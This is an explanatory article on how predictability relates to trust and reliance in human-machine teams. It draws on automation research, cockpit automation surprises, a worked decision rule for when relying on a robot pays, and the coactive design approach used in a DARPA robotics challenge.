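# Predictability and Trust in Human-Machine Teams

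## What trust, reliance and predictability mean in a human-machine team

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one machine whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. Such a team may pair a pilot with an autopilot, a rescue worker with a search robot, or a programmer with an AI agent that writes code. Each partner must act on an expectation of what the other will do. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust affects how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other. Researchers still disagree about how much that trust depends on predictability, meaning how well a partner can foresee what the machine will do. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use trust, reliance and confidence almost interchangeably in everyday speech.

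### An operator and an aiming aid

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) studied teams of one person and one software agent in the laboratory. Thirty people played a video game in which missiles fall towards a row of cities. The agent steered a crosshair towards the missiles, but the player could take over the crosshair at any moment, and only the player could fire. Researchers in the field call the person in such a team the operator, meaning someone who works with, supervises or can override the machine.

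The researchers made four imperfect agents by varying two things separately. In simulations without a human player, two of the agents hit about 70% of the missiles and the other two about 30%. Within each pair, one agent always aimed off to the same side of the target (above and to the right, say), with some scatter around that point, while the other's errors fell in any direction. The game gives each of the main terms something to refer to:

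- Reliability is how often the machine does its task correctly, here the 70% or the 30%.
- Predictability covers the machine's failures as well as its successes. It includes foreseeing when the crosshair will be off, and on which side.
- Confidence is how sure the operator is that the agent will act in a given way.
- Reliance is behaviour that lets the outcome depend on the machine, such as leaving the crosshair alone and firing where it points.
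- Trust is an attitude, roughly the operator's view that the agent will help to save the cities.

The agent that hit 70% of the missiles with randomly scattered errors was fairly reliable but hard to predict. Its operator could learn that about three shots in ten would miss, but not which ones. The agent that hit 30% and always erred to the same side was unreliable but easy to predict. Once an operator noticed the pattern, they could let the agent bring the crosshair close and then nudge it back. That operator might be nearly certain where the agent would aim next, and so have a great deal of confidence in the sense above, while thinking very little of its help.

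Predictability also differs from reliability in that it depends partly on the observer. The researchers could establish the hit rate by running the software with nobody at the controls. But a constant error is as surprising as a random one on the first shot, and the operator can foresee it only after building a mental model, a working picture of how the machine behaves and where it fails. Daronnat and colleagues therefore set the regularity of the errors rather than their predictability, and left the players to notice the pattern.

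Whether a person and an aiming aid count as a team is debatable. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, describe human-machine teaming as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. For the closely related "human-autonomy teaming", they add distinct roles and interdependence, meaning that the partners need or benefit from each other's contribution. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, use the same features to distinguish teams from the simpler case of one operator supervising automation, such as a baggage screener with a detection tool. The missile game has distinct roles, since the agent aims and the person fires, and the result depends on both. But the person could play without the agent, so the pair is a team only in a weak sense. Much of the evidence on trust comes from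 pairs like this one or pairs that are even less like a team, so applying it to fuller teams requires some care.

### Lee and See's definition of trust

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define it as a person's attitude that an agent will help her to reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person.

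Lee and See deliberately called trust an attitude. Earlier writers had called it an expectation, a state of risk, or, in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's influential definition, a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See distinguished these using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so many things can prevent trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

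The conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability matter as much as the attitude. If nothing is at stake, or the outcome is already certain, trust isn't needed; Kohn and colleagues remark that certainty and control then replace it. This makes it hard to simply equate trust with predictability, since an operator who could foresee a machine's every move would have very little need to trust it.

Lee and See also divided the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does now and has done in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how the machine does it, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. For the aiming aid, performance is the record of hits and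 misses, process is the rule that moves the crosshair, and purpose is the defence of the cities. In trust between people, the counterparts are roughly ability, integrity and benevolence.

Predictability is one item under performance in this scheme, but when Lee and See tabulated earlier studies, they put the "predictability" of a 1967 study under process. Both placements make sense, because an operator can foresee a machine's behaviour either from having watched it for a long time or from understanding how it works. Foresight based on understanding ought to hold up better when the situation changes.

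### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Lee and See recommend calibrating trust, so that a person's trust in the machine matches what the machine can do. More trust is therefore not always better. They draw a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it.

Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, which means relying on automation when one should not. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take control even as it crashed the plane. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours with a malfunctioning navigation system until it ran aground. Distrust tends to lead to disuse, which means rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example is paper-mill operators who refused to use automated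 controllers.

A person's trust can be about right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. An operator who rates the 30% agent and the 70% agent almost alike has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, as when an operator trusts the aid with slow missiles but takes over for fast ones.

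Recent work on AI advice applies the idea to single decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that standard, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without judging any of it. Predictability is useful whatever its relation to trust, because people need some idea of which cases the machine gets wrong to know when to rely on it.

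The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites research in which well-calibrated trust did not improve results. If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to take over does not help. An operator can also reasonably rely on a machine that does the job worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important.

### Ratings and behaviour

The two main ways to measure trust are to ask people about it and to watch what they do. Daronnat and colleagues did both. After each 90-second round, the players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11, and the software logged how many seconds they had spent steering the crosshair themselves.

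Kohn and colleagues counted thirty measures of trust in use. The best-known questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist from 2000, but researchers most often wrote their own questions, frequently just one. The behavioural measures include how often people accept advice, hand over a task, double-check the machine or override it. Some are hard to interpret, because researchers treat both a quick decision to accept a recommendation and a slow reaction to an alarm as signs of trust, the latter on the theory that the person had stopped paying attention. A smaller group of measures is physiological, such as skin conductance or gaze direction.

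Ratings and behaviour sometimes agree well. In the missile game, the less time players spent in control, the higher they rated the agent, with a correlation of −0.80. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI advice, the correlation between users' reported trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95.

In other experiments, people's trust ratings have, on average, correlated only weakly with their use of automation. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports a weighted average correlation of 0.15 across earlier experiments, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people.

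Much of the conflict arises because the researchers were comparing different things. Daronnat and colleagues pooled agents that ranged from poor to flawless, and a better agent raises both trust ratings and use. The figures in *Adjust for Trust* come from averages over many users at each level of trust, which smooths out individual differences. Patton compared people with one another and found that someone who rates a machine highly is only slightly more likely to use it than someone who does not. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), fits this reading. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

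Trust is one of several influences on reliance. Kohn and colleagues also list workload, risk and the operator's self-confidence. A busy operator may leave the automation running because he has no attention to spare, and a skilled one may switch off a machine he trusts because he trusts himself more. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once, each with optional automation. The aviators' trust, as measured by questionnaire, did not predict how long they kept the automation on. The type of task predicted when they switched it on unprompted, and workload predicted when they accepted a prompt to do so. Seventeen people is a small sample for showing that a link is absent. The aviators also used 70% and 90% reliable automation about equally,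 perhaps because they did not notice the difference in five-minute trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described trusting human experts more than AI but relying on AI more, in part because of the social barriers to approaching an expert.

Some of the gap between trust ratings and behaviour probably also comes from how researchers word their questionnaires. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, argue that most questionnaires cover the qualities of a system, although trust is an attitude of the person using it. They wrote a scale to measure trust in one specific piece of advice and tested it on 385 people in the UK, who decided what to do about a described set of symptoms, read an AI's advice and decided again. Among those whose first choice differed from the advice,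 scores on the new scale were more closely associated with following the advice than scores on existing general trust scales were.

The National Academies committee objects that many studies of system performance treat trust as nothing more than reliance, or as compliance with the machine's recommendations. An experimenter who does this will record operators as trusting the machine even when they rely on it because they are overwhelmed. The experimenter also can't test whether trust leads to reliance, because the study defines them as the same thing. The committee also objects that this approach leaves out what is special about teams. Teammates have to time their actions to each other and sometimes give up a goal of their own for a joint one, and a count of overrides captures little of that.

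This leads to three views of how predictability relates to trust. The first is that trust is confident reliance on a predictable partner. The second is that joint work requires predictability, whether or not anyone calls the result trust. The third is that trust requires more than predictability. Researchers disagree about whether predictable behaviour raises trust when performance is equal, whether it helps the team do its task better, whether it causes complacency (checking a machine less than its real risk of failure warrants), and whether AI agents that use judgement can be predictable enough to trust.

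## The view that trust is confident reliance on a predictable partner

On the simplest of the three views, an operator trusts a machine when she relies on it because she is confident of what it will do. She only has to know its behaviour well enough to plan around it. She need not like the machine, believe it has good intentions or think it flawless.

Several European air traffic control centres, for example, have used the Short-Term Conflict Alert since the mid-1990s. The tool warns controllers when two aircraft are getting too close, but it also produces nuisance alerts, which are technically correct but useless because the controller has already dealt with the problem. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) report that controllers came to accept and rely on the tool despite its known reliability problems. Their explanation is that controllers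 will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and see the benefits of using it. They add that none of the evaluation reports on the alert contained the word "trust". The evaluators wanted to know whether controllers found the tool acceptable and effective, and how to reduce nuisance alerts.

The following definitions of trust come close to this view, and none mentions the machine's motives. Madsen and Gregor, quoted by Kelly and colleagues, define trust as the extent to which a user is confident in a decision aid's recommendations and actions and is willing to act on them. Riley defined it in 1994 as the operator's own estimate of the probability that the automation will get its next action or decision right, according to Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), which discusses military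 teams, defines it as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks.

Another argument for the view works by elimination. People's trust in each other is based on ability, benevolence and integrity. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, argue that machines cannot truly have benevolence or integrity, except by inheriting them from their designers. That leaves ability, which in a machine amounts to only "predictable performance". Greenberg and Marble think this is too little to call trust, which between people involves accepting one's vulnerability to another. They would rather drop the word and compare the reliability an operator perceives with the reliability the machine has demonstrated. But a defender of the view can accept their argument and keep the word, because if a machine can offer only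 predictable performance, trusting it can only mean being confident in that performance.

Trust, as Lee and See define it, would not be possible if operators had perfect foresight, but they rarely do. On this view, trust applies when an operator has good reason to expect the machine to do its part, but isn't certain it will and would lose something if it didn't.

### How confidence, reliance and predictability fit together

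One way to connect the terms is to analyze predictability as a combination of reliance and confidence. On this account, a partner is predictable to an operator when she is confident about what it will do and can rely on that when she acts. This analysis is not an established definition. Greenberg and Marble reduce a machine's trustworthiness to predictable performance, but they do not analyze predictability in terms of reliance and confidence.

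The analysis usefully ties predictability to a purpose. If people can correctly predict only that a delivery robot will arrive some time this afternoon, the robot is predictable enough for someone who will be home all day but not for someone who has to catch a train.

This view makes predictability depend too much on the operator's state of mind. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were confident in their navigation system and relied on it, so the system would count as predictable to them even while the ship drifted off course. Requiring the confidence to be well founded would make the analysis circular. Confidence is well founded when the machine behaves regularly and the operator has learned the regularity, which is what people ordinarily mean by predictability.

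Human factors researchers usually put predictability first in a causal chain. The machine behaves regularly, the operator learns to predict what it will do, she becomes confident in it, and her confidence leads her to rely on it. Any of these links can fail. A player in the missile game may never notice that the aiming aid always errs to the same side, and an operator who is sure of a machine may still prefer to do the job herself. This ordering lets researchers measure each one separately and test whether one leads to another, which they could not do if reliance were part of predictability.

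Confidence and reliance can each occur without the other:

| | Relies on the machine | Does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | A controller lets the conflict alert watch for converging aircraft, because she knows its habits. | A player is sure that the aiming aid will steer to the left of the missile, so he aims for himself. |
| **Low confidence** | An injured rescue worker sends in a robot she doubts, because nobody else can search the building. | A driver leaves a new lane-keeping system off, because he has no idea how it handles roadworks. |

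On this view, only the controller trusts her machine. The rescue worker relies on the robot because there is no alternative, and the view rightly does not count this as trust. Definitions that leave out confidence do not make this distinction. Kelly and colleagues adapt Madsen and Gregor's definition for air traffic control, keeping the willingness to act but dropping the word "confident". Under their version, an operator who willingly follows a tool she doubts, because she has nothing better, would count as trusting it.

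The player is confident about what the aid will do, but he expects a miss. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, the psychologist Rempel discusses the same problem between people, where it makes sense to say that you can "trust your enemy to do you harm". He calls a confident expectation of a bad outcome distrust, and uses "low trust" to mean having no idea what to expect. So the view has to specify that the operator confidently expects behaviour that helps her. That behaviour may include failures, as long as she can foresee them and work around them.

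### When reliance pays

How confident an operator has to be before she relies on a machine depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be her confidence that the machine will do what she needs, *B* the gain if it does, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *s* the value of doing the task herself. She should rely on the machine when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *s*

The left-hand side is the average result of relying. Rearranging gives the threshold that her confidence has to exceed:

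*p* > (*s* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a rescue worker can either send a robot to search a room or search it herself. If the robot does the job properly, the result is worth 10, since she stays out of danger. If it misses someone, the loss is 30. Her own search is worth 4 on average, after allowing for the danger and the chance that she misses someone. The confidence threshold for relying on the robot is 34/40, or 0.85. If her confidence in it is 0.9, relying on it is worth 9 − 3 = 6 on average, which beats 4. If her confidence is 0.8, relying on it is worth only 8 − 6 = 2, so she should search the room herself.

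The threshold moves a long way when the stakes change:

| Situation | *B* | *L* | *s* | Reliance pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 4 | 0.85 |
| A miss by the robot costs three times as much | 10 | 90 | 4 | 0.94 |
| A second team will check the room anyway | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 |
| She can search almost as safely as the robot | 10 | 30 | 8 | 0.95 |
| She is injured, and the room will otherwise go unsearched | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0.25 |

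The robot and its predictability are the same in every row. The injured worker should send it in even if her confidence is only 0.3, because she would lose 18 on average by doing so and 20 by leaving the room unsearched. Reliance without confidence can therefore be reasonable. The threshold rises when the possible loss grows relative to the gain, or when the operator's own work becomes more valuable. Larger stakes alone don't raise it, because the threshold stays the same if all three values double.

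Tripling *L* while leaving *s* at 4 assumes that only the robot's mistakes become more harmful, but the operator's own mistakes often would too. Suppose she finds people 90% of the time and we subtract 2 for the effort and danger of going in, which is one way of arriving at the original 4 (9 − 3 − 2). If a miss by either of them now means a loss of 90, her own search is worth 9 − 9 − 2 = −2, and the threshold rises only to 0.88. As the loss grows further, the threshold approaches 0.9, her own success rate. When a failure is equally bad whoever commits it, she is mainly comparing her confidence in the robot with her confidence in herself.

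Experiments support this comparison. Kelly and colleagues report that Lee and Moray showed in the 1990s that operators' reliance depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. Williams, Yuh and Jain model the two together for the same reason in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*. Lee's thesis also cites Riley's finding that risk and workload may affect the choice between automatic and manual control more than trust does. We would expect this if *p* stands for trust, as it does under Riley's definition, because risk enters the rule through *L* and workload through *s*. It would also help explain why trust ratings often predict use poorly.

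The rule also shows why predictability is useful even when it leaves reliability unchanged. Suppose the robot searches 80% of rooms correctly, and the rescue worker can't tell in advance which ones. Her confidence is 0.8 for every room, so she should search them all herself, for an average of 4. Now suppose she knows that the robot fails only in smoky rooms. She can send it into the clear rooms and search the smoky ones herself. If her own search is still worth 4 in smoke, her average rises to 8.8. The robot is no more reliable, but she now uses it for four out of five rooms instead of none. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a 2017 survey of ways to keep people's trust in autonomous systems appropriate, cites an experimenter who noted that operators could learn to trust an unreliable system if it was consistent.

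Teams can also lower the threshold instead of raising their confidence. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that the level of trust a mission requires changes over time. Trust that is sufficient for searching an empty building may be too low for deciding whether to abandon the search and evacuate a civilian. They propose keeping trust "good enough" for the moment, either by building it up or by giving people more control of the robot so that the team needs less trust. Taking control lowers the threshold by limiting the harm the robot's mistakes can do.

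### Predictability as a stage or a part of trust

The decision rule takes the operator's confidence as given. Psychologists have tried to explain how confidence in a partner develops, and their best-known model starts with predictability. In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust into predictability, dependability and faith.

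Predictability concerns specific behaviour. For example, someone whose partner has come home on time for months expects it again tonight. Dependability is a judgement of the partner's character, and one of the questionnaire's items for it asks whether he or she keeps promises. Faith goes beyond the evidence, and an item for it asks about feeling secure with the partner in unknown new situations. The three were expected to develop in this order as a relationship matured.

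Forty years later, Rempel says that the study was seriously underpowered by today's standards and that readers should treat its results as preliminary. But he has kept its central idea that trust depends on how certain a person is that the future will unfold as expected. This makes the model more compatible with the view than it first appears, because dependability and faith are also predictions, made about a wider range of behaviour and from less evidence.

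Some of Rempel's later work counts against this view. With Connery Knox, he studied people who had rebuilt trust in a relationship after a betrayal. Actions that showed commitment predicted rebuilt trust even after accounting for other actions, such as apologising and being extremely consistent. After a betrayal, at least, people seem to want more than predictable behaviour. It is less clear what the equivalent of showing commitment would be after a machine has failed.

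Muir applied Rempel's model to machines in the late 1980s, combining it with the sociologist Bernard Barber's account of trust. Barber had described trust as three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that others will do their jobs competently, and that they will put their duties to others before their own interests. Muir made a grid that pairs each of these expectations with each of Rempel's stages. Each cell describes what a person expects of a partner at a given level of experience.

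A pump in a milk pasteurisation plant, the setting of her later experiments, can illustrate the row for competence. At first the operator expects the pump to hold its flow rate because it has done so all morning. With more experience, the operator concludes that it is a good pump. Eventually she expects it to cope with a load she has never seen it handle.

Muir predicted that trust in machines would grow in that order, but when she and Neville Moray tested this, the results suggested the reverse, with faith coming first, according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*. Lee tested the model again in three studies, two with a reprogrammed version of the pasteurisation plant and one with a simulated partly automated car. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust, both at the start and later on.

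Neither order fits a theory in which operators start to trust a machine only after observing it. A newcomer has no record to go on, so her trust has to come from elsewhere, such as her opinion of machines in general or of the people who built this one. But on this view, trust is confidence about the machine's behaviour, however the operator came by it, so predictability doesn't have to come first. Lee's result is a greater problem, because it suggests that people consider whether a machine is dependable more than whether its individual actions are regular. Even so, the evidence is thin. One of the studies had only 12 participants, all male students. Ratings of predictability and dependability are also likely to be correlated, in which case a small difference in the data could make either one the better predictor.

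More recent work on robots treats predictability as a lasting part of trust rather than an early stage of it. Webb and Hunt take their model from Lewis and Marsh's *What is it like to trust a rock?* (2022), which describes trust as a heuristic that people use in many situations, including with machines. The model divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Webb and Hunt expect each team member to keep estimating all three for every teammate, based on what they see and what others report. A robot could be highly capable but not very predictable, or it could be both capable and predictable but put its own task ahead of the team's.

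In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the three components. People and robots collected points, some for an individual task and some for a shared one. The researchers took shared points as a sign of integrity and individual points as a possible sign of capability. For predictability, they counted the messages a person sent to the robot, assuming that more messages meant more uncertainty. They also suggested that predictability would be higher when the two stayed close together. These measures are rough, which the researchers acknowledge by calling them an "initial operationalization". An individual point could mean that a teammate is capable or that it is selfish. Frequent messages might come from a confused person, or from one who has learned that the robot responds well to instructions.

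The view looks incomplete if predictability is only one of three parts of trust, but a defender can reply that the other two, capability and integrity, describe what the operator is predicting. Calling a robot capable means expecting it to manage the task, and crediting it with integrity means expecting it to put the team first even when its own task conflicts with that. This reply works fairly well for robots, whose integrity in the experiment depended on which points they collected. It is harder to say whether it works for people, or for machines that resemble people more closely.

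### Past behaviour and new situations

Robert Hoffman and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty in *Trust in Automation* (2013). A person's experience with a machine may not justify predictions about what it will do in a new situation. They therefore describe trusting as continuing exploration, in which an operator never finishes learning what to expect from the machine as circumstances change.

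The difficulty is partly statistical. If a robot has worked in 100 rooms without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is reliable enough for the rescue worker with a threshold of 0.85. But the calculation assumes that the next room is like the previous hundred. If it differs in a way that affects the robot, the record puts no limit on the risk.

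In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. According to Konaev and colleagues, investigators found that its driving system had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but was much worse with pedestrians who did something unexpected, such as jaywalking or walking alongside a bicycle. Anyone who had relied on the simulations to predict the car's behaviour would have been confident in a wrong prediction.

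Greenberg and Marble describe how this can happen without warning. A machine may do what the operator expects, but for a different reason from hers. If the feature it was responding to later changes while everything she pays attention to stays the same, the machine will do something new in a situation that looks familiar to her. They suggest that designers might, for the same reason, have a machine follow certain human rules that it does not need. A robot that heat cannot damage might still keep away from fires, so that the people working with it can predict where it will go.

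They also point out that an operator learns very little about failure from a nearly perfect record. After 999 successes in a row, the thousandth trial may be the first time she sees the machine go wrong, and they argue that a single failure can quickly destroy the trust she has built up. They recommend helping people understand when, how and why a system will fail, even if the system is less reliable overall.

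That recommendation contains the best reply to Hoffman and colleagues. Their argument defeats the view if predicting a machine means extrapolating from its past behavior, but not if it means reasoning from an understanding of how the machine works. An operator who knows that a robot finds people by their body heat can foresee that it will have trouble in a burning building, even if she has never used it in one. On this reply, operators learn to predict a machine by exploring what it does, and they have to keep exploring because conditions change.

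Some experimental evidence supports this view. Kelly and colleagues describe studies by Dzindolet and colleagues in which university students used an automated aid to identify targets in combat. Students who had information about the conditions in which the aid was likely to make errors performed better.

The reply has limits, though, because nobody understands a complicated machine completely, and in a new enough situation an operator can't know whether her understanding still applies. She can lower her confidence, in which case, under the decision rule, she should often do the job herself. Or she can carry on as before, with something much closer to what Rempel, Holmes and Zanna called faith. This still counts as trust under the view, since she is relying on the machine with confidence, but its proponents can no longer attribute that confidence to the machine's predictability.

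The gap is widest in teams that form in an emergency. Firefighters who meet an unfamiliar robot at the scene have no record of its behaviour and do not understand how it works. Webb and Hunt expect them to give it "swift trust", a provisional confidence based on what they already know, such as their past dealings with the service that supplied it. The firefighters can predict the kind of equipment their own service sends them, but very little about the robot itself.

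## The view that predictability is a requirement of joint work

Some researchers who study teamwork think predictability matters because partners have to plan around each other, whether or not they trust each other. For example, firefighters who have just met a robot may not have decided whether they trust it, but they still need to know whether it is about to come down the stairs they are going up.

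### Joint activity

An influential account of this view comes from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They define joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and they list four requirements for it:

- The participants agree, often without saying so, to work together. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact.
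- They can predict each other's actions.
- They can direct each other, which means changing what a partner does as conditions change.
- They maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's signals.

Predictability is on the list because people whose work is closely connected can plan their own actions only if they can predict what the others will do. A relay runner, for example, has to start running before her teammate reaches her.

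Klein and colleagues also apply the account to drivers on a highway, who are strangers with different destinations. Each driver wants to arrive safely, and the rules of the road let them plan around one another. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break those rules, and may turn on the emergency lights to warn others that the car is now less predictable. Whether drivers trust each other is debatable, but traffic flows as long as they can predict each other.

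Skilled teams become predictable through shared knowledge and habits built up over a long time. Organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures instead. Firefighters with a new robot also lack a shared history, so a rule that the robot always keeps to the left-hand wall would help them work around it from the first minute. A longer account, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), applies the word "interpredictability" to attitudes as well as actions, so a partner's feelings also matter on this view, but as something to predict.

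Klein and colleagues ask the same of machines. An agent should be reasonably predictable, be reasonably able to predict its teammates, and act "neither capriciously nor unobservably". In 2004 they thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully take part in a Basic Compact. But people need to be able to predict a machine even if it can't agree to anything.

They also noticed that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that an operator may be reluctant to adjust her own habits to a system that keeps adjusting to her. Suppose a robot and its partner both enter the left-hand corridor on the ground floor. If each then switches sides to cover what the other missed, they will meet again in the right-hand corridor on the first floor and in the left-hand one on the second. A robot that always went right would be easier to work with, because its partner could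 always go left.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies only to adaptation that the partner can't foresee. A colleague who slows down whenever the stairs are wet is adapting, but is still easy to predict. As one remedy, Klein and colleagues discuss setting explicit limits on what an agent may do. People can change these limits while the agent is running. The agent can adapt within them, and its partners can plan on it doing so.

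### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Aircraft cockpits are the classic example of joint work with a machine that is hard to predict. Klein and colleagues report that the most advanced automation on commercial jets often left pilots wondering what it was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the crew expects the automation to do one thing and it does another.

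An automation surprise may be caused by a failed sensor that nobody has noticed, a display that leaves out something important, or a mistaken mental model. If one dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another, a pilot who has lost track of the mode could select a gentle descent and get a steep one. Some surprises are only a nuisance, but others take the aircraft outside its safe limits or into airspace it should not enter.

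*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* draws on a series of investigations of pilots using cockpit automation, together with surveys, operational experience and incident data. Incident data can show how a surprise develops, but they don't reliably show how often surprises happen, because uneventful flights produce no reports.

Klein and colleagues describe automation that seems to behave normally until very late. Ice on the wings makes the lift uneven, and the automation corrects for it without alerting the pilots. The pilots may discover the problem only when the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct. They then take over too late or unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch as they do.

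Up to that point the aircraft had flown just as the pilots expected. They could predict its path but not how much longer the automation could keep it on that path. A good record would only have made them more confident. To foresee the failure, they needed to see how hard the automation was working. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues object that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

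### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic requirements for a machine teammate. Users must be able to see what it is doing and what it will do next, which they called observability, and must be able to redirect it, which they called directability. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, treat predictability as a third. Coactive design is their method for building robots that work interdependently with people, and it uses the terms as follows:

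- **Observability** means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to others.
- **Predictability** means acting predictably enough that others "can reasonably rely" on one's actions when planning their own.
- **Directability** means being able to influence what others do and being open to their influence. A warning counts as well as an order.

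All three apply to the person as well as the robot. For simplicity, Johnson and colleagues also count legible movement, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal, as part of predictability.

Their definition of predictability resembles the analysis that combines reliance with confidence, but it requires that reliance be reasonable, not that anyone feel confident. The *Royal Majesty*'s faulty navigation system would not count as predictable under this definition, no matter how confident the crew were in it.

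The designer's aim is to provide enough of each property to support the team's work. Johnson and colleagues warn against maximising these properties, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

They used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

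Johnson's team first tried to automate the part where the robot grasps and lifts the hose, by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator, who could, had no chance to step in. The team then played the recording one step at a time and displayed each action before the robot carried it out. The operator could now foresee a bad grasp, but she could only abort and record a new script. Finally, the team let her change, repeat or skip any step.

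Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 such scripts, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but each time the team recovered by trying again or finding another way.

The interface also displayed a virtual arm that turned green if the real arm could reach a position and red if it could not. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the other 1%. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

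The team won the competition with 52 of a possible 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so the winning robot was not noticeably steadier. That fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that their system was good at recovering from trouble. But one competition isn't enough to separate the effect of the design method from the skill of the people who used it.

The hose task shows how one property can make up for a lack of another. The last row of this table is a hypothetical case:

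| Missing property | What can make up for it | Example | When this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Observability and directability | The operator watches each step and corrects a bad grasp. | The robot acts faster than she can respond. |
| Directability | Predictability | The delay prevents the operator from helping the robot balance, so the designers make its walking dependable. | The robot meets ground that its designers did not expect. |
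| Observability | Predictability | A robot out of radio contact returns to the door after ten minutes, as agreed. | The robot gets stuck, and nobody knows where. |

The earlier rule for when reliance pays gives an idea of what watching and correcting a robot can be worth. In the starting case, relying on a robot that succeeds in 80% of rooms was worth only 2, against 4 for the rescue worker's own search. Now suppose that she watches through its camera and corrects some of its failures in time. If *p* is the robot's own success rate and *c* is the share of failures she corrects, the two of them together succeed at a rate of

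*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

If she corrects half of the failures, this comes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and relying on the robot is worth 6. This is better than searching herself as long as the time and effort of watching reduce that value by less than 2. If a delay prevents her from correcting anything, *c* is zero and she should search the rooms herself.

### Working out who depends on whom

A designer still has to decide which teammate needs to see, predict or direct what. Johnson and colleagues work this out with an interdependence analysis table, which a designer completes as follows:

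1. Break the job into subtasks.
2. List the capacities that each subtask requires, such as knowledge, sensing, judgement or strength.
3. List the possible divisions of roles. In each, one teammate is the performer and the others are supporters.
4. Rate whether the performer has each capacity fully, has it but not with complete reliability, has too little of it, or lacks it.
5. Rate whether a supporter's help is impossible, required, useful for reliability or useful for efficiency.
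6. Choose which forms of help to support, and work out what observability, predictability and directability each one needs.

Johnson and colleagues call interdependence hard when help is required and soft when it is optional. A robot that can lift up to 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A robot that usually recognises coffee mugs could manage alone, but would make fewer mistakes with a person's help. They suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence.

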